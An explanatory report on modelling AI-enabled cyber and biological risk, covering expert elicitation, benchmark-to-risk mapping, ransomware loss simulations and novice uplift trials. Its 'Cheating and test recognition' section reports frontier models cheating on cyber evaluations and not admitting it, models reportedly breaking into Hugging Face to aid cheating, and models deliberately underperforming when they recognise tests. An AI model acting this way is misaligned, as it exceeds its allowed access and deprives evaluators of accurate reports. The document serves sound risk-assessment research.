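Murray and colleagues pooled the groups and concluded that the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They also concluded that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

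The pooled range combines estimates from two groups that disagreed about what the tasks mean. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, unlike real malware development, which is messy and involves many connected problems. The group also doubted that many criminals know how to get good work out of an AI model.

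This disagreement can matter more than the test score. Group B's estimate is about 12 percentage points higher for an AI model that solves the hardest task than for one that solves only the easiest. For the model that solves the hardest task, the two groups' estimates are more than 30 points apart. If the other steps of the attack stay the same, the whole attack is about 1.5 times as likely to succeed as without AI under group B's estimate, and almost three times as likely under group A's.

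The experts saw their group's estimates before revising their own, so the five estimates for the hardest task are also closer to two independent opinions than to five. On the fourth task, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after the others had answered 55% and 60%. But discussion did help correct at least one probable mistake, when an expert in group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%.

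The order of the tasks may have inflated the later estimates. The experts saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. The experts also asked how well the company defended itself, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task reliably or just once, and their assumptions about these details differed somewhat. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more capture-the-flag tasks wouldn't help, and preferred evaluations closer to the steps of a risk model, such as trials with human users.

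### Nine scenarios and a baseline

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI and outside collaborators went from one step to whole attacks. They sorted attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top operations of the most capable states), and combined them with types of target and attack. From the possible combinations they kept nine:

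| Attacker | Scenario |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing that diverts a company's invoice payments |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using purchased passwords |
| OC2 | Stealing login details by phishing and selling them to other criminals |
| OC3 | Flooding a bank's or retailer's servers until they fail |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company |
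| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company |
| OC5 | Espionage against an aerospace and weapons contractor |

They dropped any scenario in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine scenarios left can't be used to estimate how widespread uplift is across cybercrime.

The team next estimated the yearly loss from each scenario without AI. It broke attacks into the broad steps of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving between systems on a network. It didn't model a typical company network in detail because data at that level are sparse and AI might help more on some networks than on others. A risk model included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack.

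For ransomware against smaller companies, the team assumed 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. All the technical steps succeed in 6.4% of attempts, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives losses of roughly $102 million a year.

Even this baseline required a lot of judgement because published figures varied widely. The average ransom payment was about $550,000 in one source and $3.9 million in another, and estimates of the share of victims who pay ran from about 30% to at least 56%. The team chose $550,000 and 30%, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack, including victims who pay nothing. It then added $650,000 for recovery costs. As a rough check, the team calculated that each ten-person gang would take in about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which seemed plausible.

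One expert reviewed each baseline. Murray and colleagues describe in their methodology paper how they tested whether such reviews catch errors. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and planted errors. The team also worries that reviewers who start from a finished model will stay too close to its numbers.

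### From 24 benchmarks to two

To estimate the effect of AI, the team needed KRIs, and it looked for them among about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. A suitable benchmark had to meet these conditions:

- The best AI models still score well below the maximum.
- Researchers in the field accept it as a good measure.
- Its tasks resemble steps in the attacks.
- Scoring follows fixed rules and doesn't rely on another AI model's judgement, so that old and new results are comparable.
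- Its tasks can be put in order of difficulty.

Most candidates failed because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used an AI model as the judge. Only Cybench and BountyBench remained. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. It has no measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, merged the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.

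Each node then got one of the two benchmarks. The ransomware model for smaller companies has ten nodes that depend on a benchmark score:

| Node | Value without AI | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | BountyBench |
| Running malicious code | 50% | BountyBench |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | BountyBench |
| Moving through the network | 65% | Cybench |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | Cybench |
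| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | Cybench |
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | BountyBench |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | BountyBench |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | Cybench |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | Cybench |

The team acknowledges that some of these pairings are weak. Neither benchmark fits movement through a network well. The team uses Cybench to help estimate the chance of payment because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files, which may affect the negotiation. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which is the first step in several of the nine attacks.

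### Turning a score into a "hardest task"

The questions put to the experts describe a hypothetical AI model that solves a given task more than 90% of the time, solves all easier tasks, and mostly fails at harder ones. Real models' results don't divide as cleanly by difficulty, so the team needed a rule for matching real models to hypothetical ones.

The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which had found five of the flaws. These ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, and their ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated task 14 as the hardest that the AI could solve.

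The imaginary AI model solves only the 14 easiest tasks. The real model, o3, had three tries at each task and solved only two of those 14, but it also solved three much harder ones. Expert estimates of what the imaginary model could do for a criminal are therefore not estimates of what o3 could do.

Cybench needed a similar conversion. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks it ran, or about 20 tasks. The team counted the tasks Anthropic did not run as failures and placed the model at about the 20th of 42 tasks (the benchmark's online version has two extra). The human experts had rated only five tasks, and the nearest one below the 20th had taken the fastest team 11 minutes to solve, compared with 45 minutes for the 20th. The human estimates for "current" AI therefore describe a noticeably weaker model than the score implies.

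### What the experts estimated

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked only on the ransomware model for smaller companies. With ten nodes and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range, a level of confidence and a reason for each. They first made their estimates alone, then discussed them in an online meeting moderated by experienced forecasters, and then estimated again.

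The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. But the experts' reasons suggest they also disagreed about how crime works.

A hacking benchmark provides no evidence about how many groups will carry out ransomware attacks or how many attacks they will attempt. Some experts pointed out that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. For example, LockBit, once the most active operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. AI could lead to more attempts by automating the slowest technical work, but gangs might hold back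 because more attacks attract more police attention.

The chance that the victim pays was among the probabilities experts disagreed about most. Several found it hard to infer anything about ransom negotiation from a coding score. One argument was that AI models' skills used to improve together, so a model that was good at coding was also good at negotiating, but that newer training methods have weakened this connection.

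The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has reason to give a wider range. The team measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The results ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, as if the benchmark made no difference to that node. The team considered this an anomaly, but it may be reasonable for some nodes.

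### Language models as estimators

For eight of the nine scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a panel of human experts to make the estimates. They had the model take the roles of five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

The humans and the language model both estimated the values in the ransomware model for smaller companies, so their estimates can be compared directly. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%.

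Differences of that size compound because the risk model multiplies the quantities together. An estimator whose figures are 50% lower for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack will produce one-eighth of the total loss. In the simulation, the increase in total loss was much larger with the human experts' estimates than with the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Their close agreement on probabilities is therefore of limited use to someone who needs the total.

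The language model's uplift estimates were also lower for some harder tasks than for easier ones, which is inconsistent with its instructions, because they described an AI model that could solve the easier tasks as well. The five roles' estimates agreed more closely than the human experts' did, perhaps because the same language model produced them all. Unlike the humans' ranges, the roles' ranges did not widen steadily as the AI became more capable.

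Quarks and colleagues, also at SaferAI, had already tested the method. According to the summary by Murray and colleagues, the language model could estimate the difficulty of Cybench tasks from their descriptions, and its estimates moved in the expected direction when the attacker was more skilled or the defences were stronger. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, apparently the more cautious one. When the team gave it scores on both benchmarks for the same AI models, the two uplift estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

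These tests mostly measure consistency, so a language model that is wrong in the same way every time would pass them. A match with one human group is also weak support for the model's estimates when the other group disagrees. Jackson and colleagues raise a further concern about circularity in their paper on the 2026 workshop, since the estimator is the same kind of system as the one whose risk it estimates. Workshop participants still wanted to see the approach tested further, because people who know both AI and the relevant field are scarce and expensive.

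### The estimated losses

With the AI models of October 2025, the expected yearly loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with an AI model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. In some scenarios, the increase came mainly from more attackers, while in others it came mainly from a higher chance of success or greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

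Amateur phishing had the largest increase from the AI models of 2025, which is odd for a method based on hacking benchmarks, since neither benchmark tests phishing. The language model estimator's stated reasons were that existing AI can write personalised emails and collect information about victims. These reasons are sensible, but they come from the estimator's general knowledge and don't depend on the AI's Cybench score.

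The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the expected loss fell. The language model argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. But the team also found a statistical cause. For quantities, it used a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

As an invented example, suppose the baseline for the number of groups runs from 5 to 60, with 10 as the most likely value, which gives an average of 17.5. If the language model then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 11, but gives a narrower range of 8 to 14, the average is 11. The risk model therefore records a fall of more than a third, even though the most likely value rose. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so this effect probably reduced the estimated uplift in some of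 the other scenarios too.

For ransomware against smaller companies, the language model's estimates produced these yearly losses over 100,000 simulated draws:

| AI available to attackers | Most common result | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| Solves every task on both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

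The most common result nearly doubles, but the top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The $102 million baseline doesn't belong in this table, because the team calculated it by multiplying its best estimates together without running a simulation. Comparing it with the $103 million figure would wrongly suggest that AI made almost no difference.

It is also unclear which further measurement would narrow these ranges most. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues had pointed to the quantities, but in the nine models the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed about equally to the width of the ranges.

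The team describes the results as illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. It thinks they can still help with comparisons, such as which attacks or defences to look at first. These comparisons also need some care, because the narrow ranges affect some scenarios more than others and could change their order.

### Where the mapping breaks

A curve that maps benchmark scores to risk gives the same estimate for any two AI models that solve every task, even if one is far more dangerous. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55% by that October. BountyBench had more room left, with a best known score of 12.5%. But its public ranking did not yet include the newer AI models, so the team thought it was probably underestimating them.

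Those scores are now more than a year old. The estimates for "state of the art" AI describe models that developers have long since improved on. The estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably more relevant today, but the experts were least certain about them. Under the team's criteria, a benchmark no longer qualifies once the best models have mastered it. Replacing it requires consulting the experts again, and Murray and colleagues estimate that one risk model takes each expert up to a month of part-time work.

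Better benchmarks would help with this, and Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants welcomed open-ended tests on simulated networks, like those of the UK's AI Security Institute. But evaluators usually design tests to be repeatable and to compare AI models, while a risk model has to account for what happens when attackers and defenders adapt. The workshop paper describes expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for this gap. Relying on it too heavily shifts the uncertainty from the test to the experts' judgments, where it is harder to examine.

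The networks behind the nine models also work in only one direction, from a benchmark score to the chance that the attack succeeds. If police discovered that gangs using AI gain administrator privileges far more often than expected, a fully specified Bayesian network would update the other steps as well. The SaferAI networks can't, because the experts estimated each step only on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded. Someone would have to revise the estimates for the other steps by hand.

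Two more assumptions affect how a company could use the results. The risk models assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, so they leave out refusals, account bans and other safeguards. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past these safeguards, and a KCI could be used there. The models also assume that defenders don't respond to AI-assisted attacks, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This assumption is less plausible when the predicted losses are larger, since companies that lose a lot of money to ransomware will spend more on preventing it.

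### Asking for the total instead

A simpler alternative is to show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them how much damage it will cause in a year. Two benchmark scores may be among the least informative facts available about the newest models. Experts could also consider how the model handles long tasks, what testers managed to do with it, and how criminals and companies are likely to react.

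Those reactions could matter more than any single step. If an attack becomes very profitable, the number of attempts may rise sharply. It may also level off as the easiest victims run out, defenders use the same AI to find and fix flaws, or governments intervene. An expert who estimates the total can account for these reactions, at least roughly, but they don't fit into an estimate of the chance of gaining administrator privileges given that an AI can solve a certain Cybench task.

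Breaking the question down can also hide disagreement. Experts may agree on every step but disagree about how the steps fit together, and so about the total. Because the people who built the risk model already chose how to combine the steps, the final range leaves out this disagreement and will look narrower than it should.

The case for the detailed approach is that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different attack. This problem arose in the pilot even with a question about one step. If experts give different totals, nobody can tell whether they disagree about AI or about the scenario. A company deciding where to put its safeguards also needs to know which step contributes most to the risk, and a single total doesn't show that.

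Murray and colleagues note that more detailed questions are easier to answer and to match with benchmarks, but that experts asked about a broader outcome can draw on knowledge of routes the modeller left out. As a compromise, the researchers stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it.

The objection seems right about total losses but weaker about individual attack steps. A risk model that leaves out how attackers and defenders react is a poor basis for predicting a year's losses, even if experts estimate its nodes carefully. It can still show where an AI model would help an attacker most. Asking the same experts to estimate both the steps and the total would be a useful check, because a large difference between their direct estimate of the total and the one calculated from the steps would suggest that the risk model is missing something important.

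### Beyond cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues intend the method for all four risks in the EU's *Code of Practice*, but cyber offence is the easiest place to start because it has many benchmarks, some records of past losses and a shared catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent catalogue exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation or for loss of control.

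For biological weapons, Halstead and Righetti start their estimates from the hypothetical result of a trial with human users. In one example, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science students who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and they estimate how much more likely this makes an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Starting from what people can do with an AI model avoids having to guess how performance on a benchmark task translates into help for a novice, but the estimate still depends on how many people would try. Loss of control raises a different problem because there is no baseline risk without AI against which to measure an increase.

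## Experiments on whether evaluation scores predict real-world capability

Halstead and Righetti had to imagine the result of a trial with human users. In the summer of 2025, Righetti helped run a real trial, in which AI models were less useful than most experts had predicted. Around the same time, testers in Britain began letting AI models operate freely on whole simulated computer networks. These experiments matter to risk modellers because every curve that links a benchmark score to an attack step depends on the score reflecting what happens outside the test.

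### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out how to complete three core tasks that together represented the work of making a virus.

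Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices many of the same AI models but had them work only on a computer. The novices worked on biology questions and coding problems from eight benchmarks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
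| Laboratory: growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Laboratory: a typical task, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
| Computer: accuracy across the benchmarks | over 17% | about 5% | 4.16 (2.63–6.87), as a ratio of odds |
| Computer: Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | – |

In the main result from Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times. They describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their sample was also small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the coding tasks. Even so, the results differ greatly from those in the laboratory. On the virology test, novices with AI also outscored experts without it, who scored 22.2%.

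The laboratory result is weaker evidence against uplift than it first appears, because only nine people finished all three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A likelihood ratio better describes what the trial showed. A split of four and five is roughly 0.4 times as probable if AI doubles the odds of finishing as it is if AI has no effect, so someone who thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of a doubling at about 30%. For a tripling, the same calculation gives about 14%. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large effect in mid-2025, but only mild evidence against a moderate one.

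The AI group also showed signs of a modest benefit. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and the group grew its cells about six days sooner. The researchers chose the analysis behind the pooled estimate of 1.42 after seeing how few people had finished, but the estimate is probably a better input to a risk model than "no significant difference". A modeller could enter it with its whole interval, which includes a small harmful effect.

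### What forecasters did with the result

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. This is a concern for risk models that rely on expert elicitation, because the experts who best understood the laboratory work gave the worst estimates of how novices would do at it. But the groups were small and this was a single trial.

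Participants in the survey also estimated the chance of the final harm, a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% before they knew the result and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues then asked what the participants would think if a repeat of the trial with newer AI models had a different outcome. If 25% of the AI group finished, against 5% of the internet group, their median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the AI group finished, it would be 1.3%. These answers roughly link evaluation results to estimates of harm before anyone has run the next trial. A fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubles the estimated risk. That seems reasonable, because someone who can do the laboratory work still has to want to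 cause an outbreak, obtain the materials and avoid being caught.

The height of the curve is far less certain than its slope. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen the result and each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from copying.

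### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two simulated networks to test whether an AI model can carry out a complete attack. "The Last Ones" requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives results for both isolated tasks and a whole attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no AI model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*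 reports that by May a later version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

An analyst could not have predicted how often the model would complete the 32-step network from its 73% success rate on expert-level tasks. If the steps were independent and each had a 73% chance of success, the model would complete the network about once in 24,000 attempts. It completed three attempts in ten, which implies an average of about 96% per step under the same assumption of independence. Most steps on the network are probably easier than an expert-level task, and the model can try again when something fails. The number of steps is also a poor predictor of success. Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet the same version of the model completed it half as often.

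Step 2 of the ransomware example ends when the attacker has administrator privileges, so the relevant figure for the risk model is the share of attempts that get at least that far. The completion rate and the average number of steps don't quite measure this. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, which at step 2 would let the estimate of yearly harm vary about ninefold.

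The simulated attacks also start after access to the network has been gained, so the result is no evidence about step 1. AISI acknowledges that its networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that an AI model is not penalized for setting off alerts. This makes the node's value too high for a well-defended bank, though it may be about right for a small company whose network nobody is monitoring.

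### When the test needs a different skill

Written tests make the estimate for the laboratory node too high because answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing it. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the novices, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Applying the odds ratio of 4.16 from the computer tasks to the internet group's 6.6% completion rate would have predicted that 23% of the AI group would finish. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

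*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same comparison using a British study. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those without one. CSIS points out that this is evidence about writing protocols, not about producing anything.

Missing manual skill is only part of the explanation, though. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined one of the core tasks using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 finished the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of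 29), not the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

Choosing the materials is a purely computational problem, and the AI models often got it wrong. If all 60 people who reached that stage had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate may be too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, a written test of this choice would have predicted some of the failures. A model with a high overall benchmark score can still fail the question on which a pathway depends.

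The trial also differs from a real pathway. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the tasks and simplified some of them, which made success more likely than it would be for someone starting with nothing. But participants could not ask anyone for help and could work only during the sessions, whereas a determined person would have more time.

### Weak capability elicitation

A tester who doesn't get the best out of an AI model will set the node too low. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven AI models attacked the two simulated networks with different amounts of computing power. Performance rose log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power improved it by about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. If the attackers in a scenario can use ten times as much computing power as the testers did,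 the node should therefore be higher than the test result suggests, and the modeller can estimate how much higher by extending the log-linear trend.

It is less clear whether evaluation scores predict what people can do with AI models. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, AI models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it is not clear that heavier use would have improved the group's results.

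Whether this counts as an error depends on what the node represents. If it is the chance that a novice succeeds, the estimate should include the novice's clumsiness with AI, and the AI model's own score is too high. If it is the chance that a skilled user or an autonomous agent succeeds, a trial with novices gives a figure that is too low. Righetti, in a post for the testing organisation METR (2026), adds that clumsiness may not last, because people get better at using AI models and other companies spend months building tools on top of them. Righetti therefore does not want trials to be the sole basis for an assessment, even though they may be the best single source.

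### Cheating and test recognition

AI models sometimes find a way to pass a test without doing the task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. If evaluators miss the cheating, they record a false pass, and the risk model node that uses the result ends up too high.

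An exception occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and obtained, among other things, information that helped them cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Their score on that evaluation was worthless, but the break-in was much better evidence of their ability to attack a real company than a score earned without cheating would have been. Evaluators who look only at the score would miss this evidence. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*), which should make false passes rarer.

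Test recognition mostly causes a risk model to understate the risk. An AI model that realises it is being tested can deliberately do badly, which makes the estimate at a capability node too low. It can also refuse more requests than it would in ordinary use, which makes a KCI look better than it is. Deliberate failure has the same effect on the capability estimate as poor elicitation. The size of the correction is hard to know, since it depends on how often the AI model recognises tests and how it then behaves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice at the large AI companies, mentions that developers may increasingly have to consider capabilities that undermine the tests themselves.

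### Differences between the tested and the deployed system

Active Site's participants used AI models without safety filters, so the result estimates how much the models could help a novice who had got past the safeguards. If the safeguards work, it would overstate the help available to an ordinary customer. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that safeguards did not work very well in mid-2025. Of their participants with AI, 89.6% did not indicate any trouble with safeguards. A count of people who didn't report trouble is weaker evidence than a measured refusal rate, but it is a reason for modellers to be cautious about multiplying the risk by a small number to allow for refusals.

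The participants' lack of some tools biases the node in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues note that participants had neither AI models specialised for biology nor software that automates laboratory work, and they say the trial should not be used as a worst-case estimate.

Safeguards can also change after testing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how AI models respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Most other scores hardly changed, and answering more harmless prompts is an improvement for users. But a company that had based its risk model on refusals measured at launch would have been using an outdated figure.

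### Results that arrive late

The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that AI models of 2026 cope better with badly written prompts and no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back. They think a new trial could find more uplift. A modeller who uses the 2025 figure for a current AI model will therefore probably set the node too low.

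It is difficult to say how much the trial's result would change with newer models. METR estimated in 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete had been doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would have grown nearly fourfold between the start of the trial and its publication. Performance on laboratory work may not improve at the same rate, and Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected very little change, with a median forecast of 7% for the AI group if someone repeated the trial in 2026. That forecast may be too low, although the forecasters overestimated the original result.

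Simulated networks give faster results, but they become less useful as models saturate them. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment by May 2026. Cybench had been saturating before that.

### From raw results to a pathway

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association that helped fund the laboratory trial, distinguishes three ways of drawing a conclusion from tests. In one, a relative capability assessment, a developer checks whether a new AI model scores lower than one already judged safe. This takes few resources and suits smaller models, but it doesn't work for a company's most capable model, and it carries over any errors in the earlier judgement. If the number of attackers has doubled since then, the old model may no longer be safe either.

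A bottleneck assessment tests whether an AI model can supply one capability that experts believe is holding attackers back, such as the laboratory skills a novice lacks. If it can't, the developer concludes that the risk is low. In a risk model, this means testing one node and claiming that every pathway goes through it. That claim needs its own evidence, because an attacker who can hire a trained biologist, for example, does not need an AI model to teach laboratory skills.

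A threat simulation assessment tests a substantial part of the pathway to harm at once, with and without the AI model. The laboratory trial and The Last Ones both come close to this. Because it tests the steps in one exercise, modellers don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck or estimate how much the steps tend to succeed or fail together, but the assessment still ends well before the harm occurs.

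*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, deals with the narrower problem of reducing many test results to one capability level. Irregular sorts tasks by difficulty, has the AI model attempt each one several times, and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%.

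The success rate chosen as the threshold greatly affects the capability level assigned to an AI model. Suppose a model solves 100%, 90%, 55%, 20% and 5% of the tasks at difficulty levels 1 to 5, respectively. With a 10% threshold, its capability is between levels 4 and 5. Murray and colleagues described their hypothetical AI model to experts as solving a task more than 90% of the time, and by roughly that standard this model is only at level 2. The low threshold suits scenarios where an attacker can keep trying, since 20 independent attempts with a 10% chance each have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. If the first failure would alert the victim, the high threshold is more suitable. The threshold should therefore depend on the scenario, and a company that uses the same one for every pathway will be too strict on some and too lax on others.

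Irregular then compares the levels with sets of requirements. Each set describes a combination of skills that might make a harmful operation possible, and the AI model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements in any one set. This has the same structure as a fault tree without the probabilities. It can show that a model could enable an operation, but not how often anyone will use it that way. Most of the difficulty lies in setting the requirements, which Irregular leaves to separate research on each threat.

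CSIS starts from the other end and asks how much closer an AI model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. It pictures the harm as lying behind a gate and the actor's skills and resources as a ladder with some rungs missing. The same AI model may supply the last rung for a well-equipped laboratory and leave a novice far below the gate. CSIS lists six things that an evaluation should establish, and neither of the main experiments covers them all:

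| What to establish | Laboratory trial | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| The harm and its threshold | Three tasks stand in for making a virus | Takeover of a company's network |
| The actor, and what the actor already has | A novice with a stocked laboratory | An AI agent with access to the network |
| The bottleneck that AI weakens | Laboratory skill, with no clear effect overall | About 20 hours of expert work |
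| The change in speed, scale or reliability | Cells grown six days sooner | Three, later six, of ten attempts completed |
| What still stands in the way | Obtaining materials, joining the tasks together | Defenders and alerts |
| Whether defenders gain too | Not measured | Not measured |

The list is mainly useful for checking which questions a result leaves unanswered. CSIS gives no way to convert the distance into a probability, so a modeller would still need something like the forecasters' curve.

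### When a costlier test is worth running

The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the tests that take the fewest resources. If a relative comparison shows that an AI model is well below the capability threshold, the developer can stop testing. If it doesn't, the developer looks for remaining bottlenecks and simulates the threat only when none are left. In practice, companies may run the tests at the same time or repeat them out of order, for instance using a trial with human users to check an assumption about a bottleneck.

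Righetti explains why trials now matter more. When AI models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, a low score could help rule out a risk. Models now do better than experts, and only something like a trial can show whether a high score reflects a real risk. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but within months models tend to become too capable for it to be informative. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year.

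Settling the matter would also require a larger trial. By the standard formula, the trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the internet group's 6.6%. Measuring progress through the intermediate steps would require fewer people, because every participant contributes information, not just the few who finish.

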